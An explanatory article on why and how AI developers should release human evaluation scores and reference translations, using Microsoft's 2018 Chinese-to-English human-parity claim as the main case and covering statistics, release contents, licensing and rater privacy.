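# Releasing human evaluation data and reference translations so that outsiders can check AI capability claims

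## The 2018 human-parity claim and how translation quality is judged

Human evaluation data are the individual judgments people make when they score or rank an AI system's output. In machine translation, they are the usual evidence for a claim that a system translates as well as a person. The developer hires people to score a sample of translations, averages the scores and announces the result. To check it, outsiders need the individual scores, the system's translations and the human translations used for comparison. With only the averages, they cannot recalculate the result or ask other people to judge the same sentences, so they have to trust the developer.

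Microsoft released its data along with its claim. On 14 March 2018 it announced that its researchers believed they had built the first system able to translate sentences of Chinese news articles into English "with the same quality and accuracy as a person". A shorter Microsoft post, *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018), omitted the limit to news sentences from its opening sentence. Within 24 hours TechCrunch, ZDNet and other outlets had repeated the claim uncritically, according to the trade publication Slator. In August Christian Federmann, who had developed the scoring software and co-authored the study, wrote in *Appraise Evaluation Framework for Machine Translation* (2018) that the project had "proved human parity".

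These sentences were based on at least 25,200 separate scores. Other researchers later overturned the claim using the released material, and Läubli, Castilho and Neubig (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, traced it to weaknesses in the evaluation design. Understanding how they did so requires knowing what the scores were and how Microsoft used them to claim "parity".

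### Two definitions of parity

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), the study behind the announcement, defines human parity in two ways. Under the first definition, a machine achieves parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human translation. The second, which Hassan and colleagues adopted, applies the idea to a whole test set. The machine achieves parity if there is "no statistically significant difference" between people's scores for its translations and their scores for the corresponding human ones.

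The first definition requires somebody to judge the translations equally good. The second requires only that a statistical test detect no difference, which can happen because the translations are equally good or because the scores were too few or too noisy. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) remark in a footnote to *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* that the term "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence. An equivalence test would supply that evidence. Researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the actual difference is smaller.

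Hassan and colleagues stated that parity, as they define it, applies only to a given test set and a given set of human translations, and does not mean that the machine beats the human or makes no mistakes. They also checked 500 randomly chosen sentences from their best system for errors, and found wrong words in about 8% and missing words in about 5%.

### From a slider to a ranking

Translation tests usually handle one segment, typically a single sentence, at a time. The source text is the text the system has to translate. A reference translation is a human translation of that text, which can serve as a standard for judging machine output or, as in this study, as the human competitor. Automatic metrics such as BLEU count the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a reference. These metrics are inexpensive, but two good translations of one sentence can differ in many of their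 words. Hassan and colleagues considered such metrics nearly useless for judging human or near-human work, so they paid people to judge the translations.

Microsoft used direct assessment, in which a rater sees one translation at a time and moves a slider from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("Perfectly") to indicate how accurately it conveys the meaning of another text. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose shared tasks compare systems by human evaluation, had switched to this method in 2017 after years of asking people to rank translations side by side. WMT's raters compared each translation with a reference translation, which someone who reads only English can do. Microsoft's raters had to be bilingual because they compared it with the Chinese source text instead, so that a faulty reference could not lower a good translation's score.

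People use a slider differently. Some rarely go below 70, others rarely go above it. To correct for this, Hassan and colleagues turned each raw score into a standardised score, or z-score:

$$z = \frac{x - m_r}{s_r}$$

Here $x$ is the raw score, $m_r$ is the mean of all the scores that rater $r$ gave, and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of those scores, a measure of their spread. Suppose that rater A gives three translations 70, 80 and 90, and rater B gives three others 20, 40 and 60. Rater A's scores have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and rater B's have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. The translation that A gave 80 scored 20 points higher than the one that B gave 60. After standardisation, the first has a z-score of 0 and the second has a z-score of 1, so their order reverses.

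The correction is fair only if both raters saw translations of about the same quality. If B's batch really was worse, standardisation hides the difference. Hassan and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting scores for all the competing translations of every sampled sentence. A z-score also depends on which systems are in the comparison, since a middling translation scores above average when the raters have seen enough bad ones. A mean z-score of 0.2 can therefore represent different levels of quality in different campaigns.

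The last step is to decide which differences between the systems' average scores are significant. WMT and Microsoft used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is based on the order of the scores. It combines $a$ scores for one system with $b$ scores for another, ranks them all from lowest to highest, and adds up the first system's ranks. If the two systems' scores came from the same distribution, the sum should be near $a(a+b+1)/2$. The further it is from that value, the less plausible it is that chance alone produced the gap. They used the customary threshold, under which a difference is significant if chance would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. They then grouped systems into clusters so that every system in a higher cluster is significantly better than every system in a lower one. Systems within a cluster count as tied, whatever their averages.

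Hassan and colleagues mention a paired test when they define parity, which compares the two scores for the same sentence. The rank-sum test ignores this pairing. Because some sentences are harder than others for both humans and machines, ignoring the pairing generally makes a small difference harder to detect, and under the second definition an undetected difference counts as parity.

### Nine sets of translations, six campaigns

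The test set was *newstest2017*, 2,001 Chinese sentences from news stories with an English reference translation, which WMT had released the year before. Microsoft commissioned two more human translations from a vendor, for a total of three. The vendor's translators wrote Reference-HT from scratch, with instructions not to use any online translation engine. They made Reference-PE by correcting Google Translate output, a process called post-editing.

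The other six came from machine translation systems. Three came from Microsoft's research systems, Combo-4, Combo-5 and Combo-6. Each of these collected candidate translations from several neural networks and used another model to choose among them. The fourth came from Sogou's system, which had been the best at WMT in 2017. The last two came from the public translation services of Microsoft and Google as they stood on 16 October 2017.

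Each campaign had 15 bilingual crowd workers and 20 tasks. Three workers completed each task, so each worker did four, which took about two hours. A campaign produced at least 4,200 scores, or 280 per worker, which leaves about 26 seconds per judgment, and less once the control items are counted. The control items were deliberately damaged translations, and Hassan and colleagues excluded workers who failed to give them lower scores. Workers judged sentences in random order, without the rest of the article. The people who built the systems had no access to the human benchmark translations.

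Three of the six campaigns used the same sample of sentences, Subset-1, and nearly the same raters, to test whether the scores would repeat. The other three used fresh samples. The headline result pools only the Subset-1 campaigns, because Hassan and colleagues thought that combining different samples might upset the standardisation. Each of these campaigns gave at least 609 judgments per set of translations, hence the 1,827 in the pooled result. With three judgments per task, that suggests about 200 distinct sentences, each judged about nine times across the three campaigns.

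| Cluster | Set of translations | Origin | Mean score (0–100) | Mean z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combo-6 | Microsoft research system | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| 1 | Reference-HT | Human, from scratch | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| 1 | Combo-5 | Microsoft research system | 68.9 | 0.216 |
| 1 | Combo-4 | Microsoft research system | 68.6 | 0.211 |
| 2 | Reference-PE | Human post-editing of Google Translate | 67.3 | 0.141 |
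| 3 | Sogou | Best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| 3 | Reference-WMT | Original human reference | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| 4 | Online-A | Microsoft Translator | 56.0 | −0.398 |
| 4 | Online-B | Google Translate | 54.1 | −0.468 |

The finding of parity rests on Combo-6 scoring half a point above Reference-HT, a difference that was not significant. The two human translations made without post-editing differed by much more, 6.4 points. Slator pointed out that Sogou's system tied with the original WMT reference, so by the same definition it had also achieved human parity, if only with that reference. Hassan and colleagues knew that the WMT reference contained errors, and included it partly to check the quality of their own two references. Still, the tie shows that a finding of parity depends heavily on which human translation is used for comparison.

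The study also reports each campaign separately, and these results are less favourable to the machine than the pooled table, which puts it slightly ahead. Combo-6 had a higher mean z-score than Reference-HT only in the first pass over Subset-1 (0.256 against 0.186). The human translation scored higher in the other five campaigns, by between 0.008 and 0.104, and it beat every research system on all three fresh samples. None of these differences was significant on its own.

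Under the second definition, a translation's result can change with the number of judgments, as happened with Reference-PE. In the third pass over Subset-1, it trailed Reference-HT by 0.099, and the test put both in the top cluster. With the three passes pooled, the gap shrank to 0.079, but Reference-PE dropped to the second cluster. The sentences and translations were the same, but tripling the number of judgments had raised the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when there is one. On one of the fresh samples, Subset-3, Combo-6 trailed Reference-HT by 0.104, with about 610 judgments for each, and that counted as parity. The table doesn't show whether more judgments would have separated them, but the gap was larger than the 0.079 that separated the two human translations in the pooled data.

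### Microsoft's data, and what Google and SDL published

Microsoft's download page, *Translator Human Parity Data* (2018), has the same date as the claim. It says Microsoft released the data to "allow external validation of our claim" and to help future research by adding two human references to the WMT test set. Hassan and colleagues explain that they collected several comparable scores per sentence partly so that others could validate the result more thoroughly. The package held the research systems' translations and the individual scores, with codes in place of the raters' names.

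Outsiders could not produce those translations themselves. The online demonstration included only some of the new techniques, and Microsoft (2019) acknowledged that the research system had not been suitable for a real-time translation service. Production models that drew on it were not available until June 2019. Without the translations, critics would have had to test a different system from the one in the claim.

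It was already normal for researchers to publish the human judgments behind their results. WMT offers the raw data from its campaigns since 2007 for download. Companies that announced near-human translation generally did not publish their judgments.

Google had come close to claiming parity in September 2016, when it moved its translation service to neural networks. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) had bilingual raters score 500 sentences per language pair from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.694, the new one 4.263 and human translators 4.636. The researchers wrote that human and machine translations were "nearly indistinguishable" in some cases, but added that the sentences were relatively simple and isolated, and that raters did not always fully understand them. They also reported about 60% fewer translation errors.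 That percentage matches how much of the gap in average score between the old system and human translators the new system had closed, which is not a count of errors.

Readers could work out little more than that from the averages. Wu and colleagues printed a histogram of scores for one language pair and a few scored examples. The accompanying announcement, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016), included a bar chart, a link to more sample translations, and the admission that machine translation was "by no means solved". An additional English-to-French test used a public WMT test set, so anyone could consult the source text and the human translations. For the scores, however, readers again had only averages and a few examples. The human reference averaged 4.82, compared with 4.46 and 4.44 for two versions of Google's system.

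The translation company SDL made its claim in June 2018, three months after Microsoft. In a press release, SDL (2018) announced that professional translators had labelled over 90% of its system's Russian-to-English output "as perfect". A longer account by SDL describes a reasonable procedure. Translators scored human and machine translations without knowing which was which, and the company found that the machine's score was as high as the human's 95% of the time. Neither text gives the number of raters or sentences, or identifies the test set, and the longer one prints only four sample sentences. In the fourth, the US stock market opens with moderate growth of 0.4–0.5% in the source text and the human translation, but the machine translation gives the figure without indicating growth. Readers cannot tell whether SDL's raters saw this sentence, whether they noticed the error, or what score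 they gave it.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) compared the claims of Microsoft, Google and SDL and re-examined Microsoft's, the one for which they had data. They wrote that their paper would not have been possible without Microsoft's release. They closed by offering to test the systems of Google, SDL or any other developer that claimed human parity, "should material be made available". This was an open invitation in print, and neither Google nor SDL is recorded as having refused it.

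## What to include in a release

Microsoft's data package is a 1.3-megabyte zip file. It holds most of what outsiders need to analyse the original judgments again (recomputation) and to have new people judge the same translations (re-evaluation).

### Inside the Microsoft package

According to Microsoft's download page, the package contains six English versions of *newstest2017*: the two human translations Microsoft commissioned, the output of its three research systems, and the output of one public translation service, Online-A-1710.

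All six translations cover the full 2,001 sentences, although Microsoft's raters scored only samples. Microsoft drew these samples at random, so they consisted of scattered sentences from many news stories. Because the translations were complete, Toral and colleagues could show new raters whole stories in their original order.

The rest of the package consists of the judgments on all four samples. Each judgment has an anonymous rater ID, a segment ID, a system ID, a type, a raw score from 0 to 100, and the times at which the rater started and finished. The type is TGT for a first judgment and CHK for a repeated judgment of the same translation. Four invented rows show what such a file looks like:

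| Rater | Segment | System | Type | Score | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r07 | 0412 | Combo-6 | TGT | 78 | 10:02:11 | 10:02:39 |
| r07 | 0412 | Reference-HT | TGT | 84 | 10:31:05 | 10:31:30 |
| r07 | 0412 | Combo-6 | CHK | 71 | 10:47:20 | 10:47:43 |
| r12 | 0412 | Combo-6 | TGT | 55 | 14:15:02 | 14:15:05 |

Rater r07 first scored the human translation 6 points higher than Combo-6's. When r07 saw the Combo-6 translation again 45 minutes later, they scored it 7 points lower than before, so a 6-point gap from this rater on one sentence means little. Rater r12 scored the translation after three seconds, hardly long enough to read a Chinese sentence and its English version. A developer who published only Combo-6's average score for this segment, 68, would hide both problems.

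Anyone counting the real rows has to allow for identical translations. If several systems produced the same English sentence, Microsoft's raters judged it as one item, and the score counted for each of those systems. The package also includes a combined version of the three passes over Subset-1, so anyone who loads it together with the separate data will count those judgments twice.

The package omits the Chinese source text, the original WMT reference and the Sogou system's output, but Hassan and colleagues gave the exact names of these files on WMT's website. The code for recomputing the clusters was also separate, in the public GitHub repository of Appraise, the rating software. It runs the rank-sum test in Python, whereas WMT had used R, and Hassan and colleagues considered the two versions equivalent. They linked to the repository without specifying a version. WMT went on using Appraise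 for years, so somebody who downloads the code today may not get what Microsoft ran in 2018.

### Were Google's translations in it?

Hassan and colleagues list what the package contains and what they chose not to redistribute. Neither list includes the output of Google Translate, which they call Online-B-1710, and the download page does not mention it. The package certainly included scores for Google's output, because Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, recalculated the average from 1,629 of them. Toral and colleagues, who had new raters compare Google's translations with Microsoft's, write that they took Google's translations from Microsoft's data too.

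The published descriptions do not resolve this. The zip file may contain a translation that Microsoft forgot to list, Microsoft may have sent it separately, or there may have been a mix-up. Microsoft's download page describes Online-A-1710 only as an "online machine translation service", so readers need the paper to learn that the service was Microsoft's own. A two-line key in the package would have made this clear.

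Google's output would also help outsiders check whether the translators of Reference-HT worked from scratch. If they had corrected that output instead, it would have a high BLEU score against their translation. Hassan and colleagues report that Google's output scores 46.97 against the post-edited Reference-PE but only 17.70 against Reference-HT, which suggests that the translators followed their instructions. To repeat this calculation, outsiders need Google's output from October 2017, which they cannot get from today's service.

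### What each field is for

The table gives the main checks that outsiders lose if a developer leaves out a field or a set of texts.

| Released item | What outsiders cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Rater ID | Standardise the scores; measure agreement between raters; see whether one harsh or careless person affects the result |
| Segment ID | Count the distinct segments; compare two systems on the same segment; match scores to other facts about the text |
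| System ID | Compare systems at all |
| Type (first or repeated judgment) | Remove repeats from the sample; measure how consistently raters score |
| Raw score | Redo the standardisation after excluding some judgments; look at the spread of scores |
| Start and end times | Test for rushed work; reconstruct the order in which each rater saw the translations |
| System outputs | Carry out a re-evaluation; look for errors that the raters missed |
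| Human reference translations | Have new raters judge the human competitor; check whether it was a good one |

Standardised scores are a poor substitute for raw ones, because removing a few of a rater's judgments changes the z-scores of the rest. Graham and colleagues removed the repeated judgments from Microsoft's data, which reduced the number per system from 1,827 to about 1,629. They could do this only because the package labelled the repeats and included the raw scores.

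The rater and segment IDs are most useful together. Toral and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Microsoft's scores that allowed for differences between raters and between sentences, which required both IDs. The IDs also let outsiders calculate how much raters agreed, a figure that Hassan and colleagues had not published. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is designed for categories and doesn't suit a slider from 0 to 100, so a developer who reports agreement should name the measure used.

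Microsoft's list has no field for the campaign, so a user who wants to compare the three passes over Subset-1 has to separate them by how Microsoft divided the files or by the start times. One more column, with a campaign code, would have avoided this. Exact times can help somebody identify a rater, and a developer who is worried about this can publish the order and duration of the judgments instead.

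Releases that use newer evaluation methods need more columns. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) presents rating software that supports several of these methods. In some, raters mark each error in a translation and say how serious it is, so the release should include the position and severity of every mark, and its category if the method uses categories. In another, an automatic system marks likely errors first and raters correct its marks. The developer should then release both the system's marks and the final ones, so that outsiders can tell whether the raters found the errors themselves or left the system's marks in place.

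### What outsiders had to find elsewhere

Microsoft's package has no field for several facts that critics of the parity claim needed, the most important being the original language of each segment. Of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in WMT's test set, 1,001 came from news first written in Chinese, and the other 1,000 were translated from English news. Microsoft's system was translating the second group back into its original language, which Toral and colleagues suspected was easier. They and Graham and colleagues could still separate the two groups in Microsoft's scores by using the segment IDs to match the scores to WMT's test set, which identifies the original language.

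Microsoft's list of fields also omitted document order. The test set consists of 169 documents, and a sentence can look correct alone but contradict the one before it. Researchers could again recover the missing information from WMT's public test set, but they could not do this if a developer had tested its system on private text.

Outsiders could not find out how qualified the raters were. Toral and colleagues objected that calling them "bilingual crowd workers" did not explain how Microsoft selected them or how well they knew the two languages. The package identifies them only by anonymous codes. A separate file with details such as each rater's native language, years of translation experience and language test result would have let outsiders check whether the more skilled raters saw a difference that the others missed. Similar details would have been useful for the vendor's translators,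 whose experience Hassan and colleagues do not describe.

Outsiders could find some of the instructions in the paper, which quotes the question that raters answered and the labels at each end of the slider. They could find a screenshot of the rating screen in Federmann's article about Appraise. The download page lists neither, nor any guidance that the raters received before they started. The wording matters because raters asked whether a translation conveys the meaning of the source may overlook awkward English.

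It is less clear whether the release includes rejected judgments. Microsoft promises "all data points collected" on its download page, but the type field has only two values, and neither marks the damaged translations used as control items. This suggests that Microsoft removed those items, and probably the excluded raters' judgments too, before releasing the data. Hassan and colleagues report "relatively few attempts of gaming or spamming" but give no number.

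The rejected judgments would have been worth including. One person contributed about a fifteenth of the scores in a campaign, so a slightly stricter or looser rule for excluding people could change a result that depends on a half-point difference. To test other rules, outsiders need the rejected judgments, the scores for the control items and the reason for each rejection.

### Documentation

A file of scores is hard to use without a description of how people produced them. Inconsistent names can also cause confusion. In one passage, Hassan and colleagues call Subset-1 "SubsetB", a name they use nowhere else in describing the campaigns. The critics' GitHub repository, *Has Neural Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018), is a simple model for a release. It contains the judgments they collected and a short outline of each file's contents.

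The Human Evaluation Datasheet, which Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz developed for research on language technology, is a questionnaire about the whole experiment that researchers fill in and publish with their results. It asks where readers can find the outputs and scores, how many outputs the raters judged, and how the researchers chose them. It also covers the number, recruitment and training of the raters, the exact quality they had to judge, the rating screen, the quality checks, and the handling of personal data.

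If Microsoft had completed such a form, it would have had to address the raters' background, the instructions and the excluded judgments. The form might not have revealed the problem of original language. Microsoft could have correctly entered "Chinese" and "English" as the system's input and output languages, even though half of the Chinese text had been translated from English. A developer therefore has to add questions specific to the task. For translation, these should cover where the text came from and how the human translators worked.

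The developer should also explain how it assigned items to raters. Zouhar and Kocmi's software can give each rater fixed tasks, let all raters draw at random from a common pool, or direct more judgments to the systems that are doing best. With a common pool, a harsh rater may see one system more often than the others and lower its average. With the third method, the number of judgments differs between systems by design. An outsider who does not know which method the developer used may miss either effect or mistake it for a fault in the data.

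Zouhar and Kocmi report that 55 of 82 papers on translation models at the 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics contained no human evaluation. They add that researchers who do run one often use their own method and document it poorly, so others cannot repeat or audit it. A documentation template helps only if people fill it in. On Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models, the entry for Microsoft's package has headings for the annotation process, the identity of the annotators, personal information and known biases, but the text under each is the placeholder "More Information Needed".

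### Licence and preservation

On its download page, Microsoft asks users to cite the paper but does not name a licence. Hugging Face lists the data under the Microsoft Public License, which Microsoft wrote for software. The dataset catalogue for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists "No known license" in its entry *msr_zhen_translation_parity*, although it loads the data through Hugging Face. Anyone who wants to publish a corrected version of the package, or reprint the translations with new scores, cannot tell from these pages whether Microsoft allows it.

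The Hugging Face entry is also a weak backup. It covers the six translations but not the ratings, and its metadata include the label "no-annotation", so a researcher searching the site for human judgments is unlikely to find it. In 2024 the repository, Microsoft's *msr_zhen_translation_parity*, held a description, a settings file and a loading script, but no data. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for msr_zhen_translation_parity* links to msropendata.com, a second Microsoft site, as the dataset's home page. The entry therefore depends on files that Microsoft hosts.

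It also depends on old software, because it uses a loading script and Hugging Face's dataset library dropped support for those in version 4.0.0. In the company's forum thread *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, one user reports the error and another suggests going back to an earlier version. Unless somebody has replaced the script since 2024, a researcher with up-to-date software cannot load even the translations this way. Plain text files with one row per judgment would have avoided this problem.

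Microsoft's publication page for Hassan and colleagues' study still listed the original package in May 2026, but that does not prove the file still downloads. Microsoft "quietly deletes downloads all the time", according to Legacy Update's *Expanding the Download Center Archive* (2025), a post by a hobbyist who preserves Microsoft downloads. The post describes how the company deleted thousands of them with less than a week's notice because they carried an outdated type of digital signature. Most of its examples are old software, so they may not apply to a zip file of translations.

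Legacy Update also reports that a data migration in July 2024 reset the publication date of every download in Microsoft's catalogue to 15 July 2024. The original date is evidence that Microsoft released its package on the day of the announcement, before it could have adjusted the data in response to criticism. A visitor who saw the later date might conclude that the company had waited six years. A public research archive such as Zenodo avoids both problems because it fixes the date of each deposit, keeps earlier versions and assigns a permanent identifier.

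### Preparing a release

Most of the gaps in Microsoft's package would have been cheap to close before the raters started work, and some were impossible to close afterwards. A developer can avoid them by working in this order:

1. Write down the claim, the statistical test and the layout of the main results table. Fill in as much of the datasheet as possible, and decide which judgments will lead to a rater's exclusion.
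2. Get permission to publish. Raters and translators should agree to the release of their work under codes, and the contract with the translation vendor should allow redistribution. Zouhar and Kocmi leave the matter of consent to whoever runs the evaluation, so the software will not take care of it.
3. Choose the test text, and record each segment's document, its position in that document and its original language.
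4. Save the output of every system for the whole test set, with the date, the version and the name of the company behind it. If a competitor's terms forbid republication, say so in the description.
5. Set up the rating software to store every field in the table above, plus the campaign. Pearmut gives raters random codes such as "calm-ligand-106" and tracks their time and their success on attention checks. Five researchers who tried it needed 11 minutes on average to set up a small working example, compared with 25 minutes for Appraise, which two of them failed to get running.
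6. Collect the judgments and keep the original file unchanged. Mark rejected judgments in a separate column with the reason, and use a script to produce the filtered version.
7. Put the source text, outputs, human translations, judgments, instructions, screenshots and scripts into one package. Explain every column and every code, and note where a combined file repeats rows from another.
8. Name a licence for each part, and deposit the package in a public archive as well as on the company's site.
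9. Before announcing the result, give the package to somebody who had no part in the project and ask for the main table. This person should work from the files alone. Every question that comes back points to something missing from the documentation, and the package is ready when the stranger's table matches the developer's.

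## Protecting raters while keeping their scores linked

A rater ID links everything one person did in an evaluation. In a Microsoft campaign, that meant about 280 timed scores per worker. Outsiders need each rater's complete record to standardise the scores, but the more a record contains, the easier it is to match with something a colleague, a client or a crowdsourcing platform already knows about the rater.

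### What breaks without the link

A developer could try to protect raters by giving several of them the same code. Suppose that rater A is generous and rater B is strict, and that each scores three translations:

| Rater | Scores for system X | Scores for system Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 80 | 90 |
| B | 30 | 40, 40 |

Both raters scored Y 10 points higher than X. If an outsider standardises each rater's scores separately, X has a mean z-score of −0.77 and Y has 0.77. If raters A and B share a code, the outsider has to standardise all six scores together, and X then has the higher mean, 0.13 against −0.13, only because the generous rater scored more of its translations.

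Giving raters a new code for every task also causes errors. Suppose one rater gives 70, 80 and 90 in a task that contains only X's translations, and 30, 40 and 50 in a task that contains only Y's. With one code for both tasks, X's z-scores average 0.85 and Y's average −0.85. With two codes, the z-scores in each task are −1, 0 and 1, so the 40-point difference between the systems disappears. Mixing the systems within each task reduces this error, but the z-scores are still less reliable because each mean and standard deviation comes from fewer scores.

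Sharing a code between raters, or giving each rater a new code for every task, also makes agreement harder to measure. If raters A and B share a code and score the same translation 80 and 30, they look like one inconsistent rater. If codes change with every task, two raters who worked on several of the same tasks look like a different pair each time, so nobody can tell whether they disagree consistently.

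### The case for publishing each rater's judgments

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) argues that developers should release individual judgments and let users decide how to combine them. Many datasets contain only the majority label for each item. Some give the share of raters who chose each label, which shows how much raters disagreed but not whether the same people keep dissenting.

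Prabhakaran and colleagues compared individual raters with the majority in three datasets of hate speech, sentiment and emotion. Agreement with the majority label was very low (a Cohen's kappa below 0.3) for 27 of 82 raters on "disgust" and more than 450 of 1,481 on sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that some of these raters may have been careless, but users who have only the majority label cannot investigate. In the sentiment data, which included raters' backgrounds, white raters agreed with the majority more than Black raters did, with an average kappa of 0.42 against 0.37.

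An average score for a translation system can hide a similar split, for instance between the most skilled raters and the rest.

The privacy objection is that judgments reveal something about raters for the same reason that they are useful. In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) point out that a person's hate-speech labels can indicate their politics. They rate the risk of exposing sensitive information as medium for people who evaluate text and high for people who write it, including translators. Scores for news translations are unlikely to reveal a rater's politics, but a record showing many judgments made in three seconds could lose a professional future work.

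This objection is stronger against publishing demographic details than against publishing scores under a code. Prabhakaran and colleagues themselves recommend releasing demographics only "when viable to do so responsibly". Most checks of a translation claim need only the scores and codes, but nobody could have found the difference between white and Black raters without the demographics.

### Pseudonymised or anonymous

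Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are pseudonymised if nobody can attribute them to a specific person without additional information, such as a list that matches rater codes to names. The organisation must keep this information separately and protect it. The Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht quotes the full definition in its guide *Pseudonymisation*. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, which don't relate to an identified or identifiable person.

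The same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) confirmed this in a dispute over a failed Spanish bank, summarised in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*. An EU agency had collected comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors and sent some to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The Court held that opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the person who expresses them, but that pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying that person. A score is also an opinion, so the reasoning probably extends to raters, although the case concerned written comments.

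On its download page, Microsoft describes the rater IDs as "(anonymized)" but does not say whether anyone kept a key. If Microsoft kept one, the data were only pseudonymised for Microsoft, even if a student who downloaded them could not identify anyone. The release predates the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, now advises against calling data anonymised when people are still identifiable. A developer could instead write "random codes; we hold the key until 1 March".

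That advice comes from the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which sets out three tests for anonymity:

- **No Record Isolation:** no unique combination of values relates to a single person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, states the test in this form.
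- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a specific conclusion about a person that could affect their rights or interests and that general knowledge would not supply.

A record of 280 scores from 0 to 100 will almost certainly be unique, so a useful release fails the isolation test. Under the draft, this calls for further analysis but doesn't settle whether the data are anonymous. Linkage is less of a problem, because the EDPB expects answers to an opinion survey to pass that test if they contain no demographic data that somebody could trace to an individual. Scores under random codes resemble such answers, so they may well be anonymous for the public. However, a public release has to prevent anyone who might download it, including the raters' colleagues, from identifying a rater, and a single identifiable rater makes the whole file personal data.

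The rules may still change. Consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, and the EU is separately negotiating amendments to the GDPR. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that national governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, while the European Parliament had yet to agree its position. An earlier compromise, described in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026), would have exempted organisations unable to identify the person, so it would not have helped a developer that held the key.

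### Worker IDs

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, gives every worker a permanent 14-character ID. Shmueli and colleagues warn that Amazon has used the same ID for the worker's account elsewhere on its sites, so a web search for it could lead to product reviews and from there to the worker's name. They cite a 2015 paper on crowdsourced translation with a figure that ranked workers and identified them by these IDs. When the same ID appears in several datasets, readers can also combine them, for example by linking a person's hate-speech labels to their translation scores.

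Developers should replace platform IDs with random codes. Hashing the IDs with a standard function, which turns each one into a fixed string, is not enough because anyone with a list of worker IDs can hash them all and look for matches.

Giving raters new codes in each release stops outsiders from following them between projects, but it also prevents legitimate comparisons. Microsoft's three passes over Subset-1 used nearly the same 15 people. If each pass had new codes, the combined data would seem to come from 45 raters, and outsiders would overestimate how independent the judgments were. Within a release, each rater should keep the same code across all campaigns whose results are pooled or compared in the claim.

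New codes don't protect raters if the developer publishes the same judgments twice. Anyone can match two copies of a 280-score record by the scores alone, so a later version that adds demographic details links those details to the original codes too. Ratings can also identify people when matched with ratings from an unrelated source. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists datasets that researchers have de-anonymised, including the film ratings that Netflix released for a competition. Few people post scores for news translations elsewhere, so this kind of attack is less likely here.

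### Clock times and comments

Exact times can identify a rater to a manager who knows who was working on Tuesday evening, or to a platform with its own logs. Releasing only durations is enough for many purposes. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) used durations to compare raters of English-to-Russian translations. Its 13 professional translators took a median of 6.31 minutes per segment for each system, compared with 34 seconds in WMT's evaluation.

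Without clock times, however, outsiders can't see whether a rater took a break, or whether two accounts always alternated, which might mean that one person was using both. A developer can still show breaks by releasing the time of each judgment in minutes since that rater's first. Detecting linked accounts requires a shared clock, so the developer should check for them before release and report the result.

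Comments are harder to make safe, because a rater may mention a home town, an employer or an unusual speciality while explaining a score. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for text anonymisation, criticises tests that count only how many identifiers a tool removes, because the tool may catch the common ones and miss the rare detail that identifies someone. A person therefore has to read the comments before release. Publishing them in a separate file without rater codes adds some protection, but outsiders can then no longer compare a person's explanations with their scores. If three people judged each segment, anyone who can tell which segment a comment is about can still narrow its author down to three codes.

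### Backgrounds and small pools

A combination of demographic details can identify a rater. The sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed had 1,481 raters, but only two described themselves as Middle Eastern and one as non-binary. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgments about facial similarity, lists each rater's age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity next to a random ID. The raters agreed to the publication of these details, but their consent does not make them anonymous.

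For translation, a few broad bands describing raters' backgrounds are usually more useful to analysts than detailed biographies. Popov and colleagues also had in-house evaluators, native Russian speakers with advanced English, use the same method as WMT's raters. The in-house group marked 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 at WMT. Outsiders need only a single column naming each rater's group to repeat this comparison. However, bands don't let them separate the effect of, say, 6 years' experience from that of 15.

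Before release, the developer should count how many people, not rows, share each combination of bands. The audit in *WELD* (2025), a dataset of emotions in a small workplace, reports groups of at least eight, above a common threshold of five. But it defined the groups partly by each person's code, so all the rows in a group belong to one person, and the figure doesn't show that anyone is hidden among eight people.

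Reporting demographics only as totals removes them from individual records, so outsiders can't relate scores to raters' backgrounds. Even group figures can reveal an individual rater's average score. If a developer reports an average score of 70 from six raters and 74 from the five native speakers among them, the sixth rater's average must be 6 × 70 − 5 × 74 = 50, assuming that everyone judged the same number of translations.

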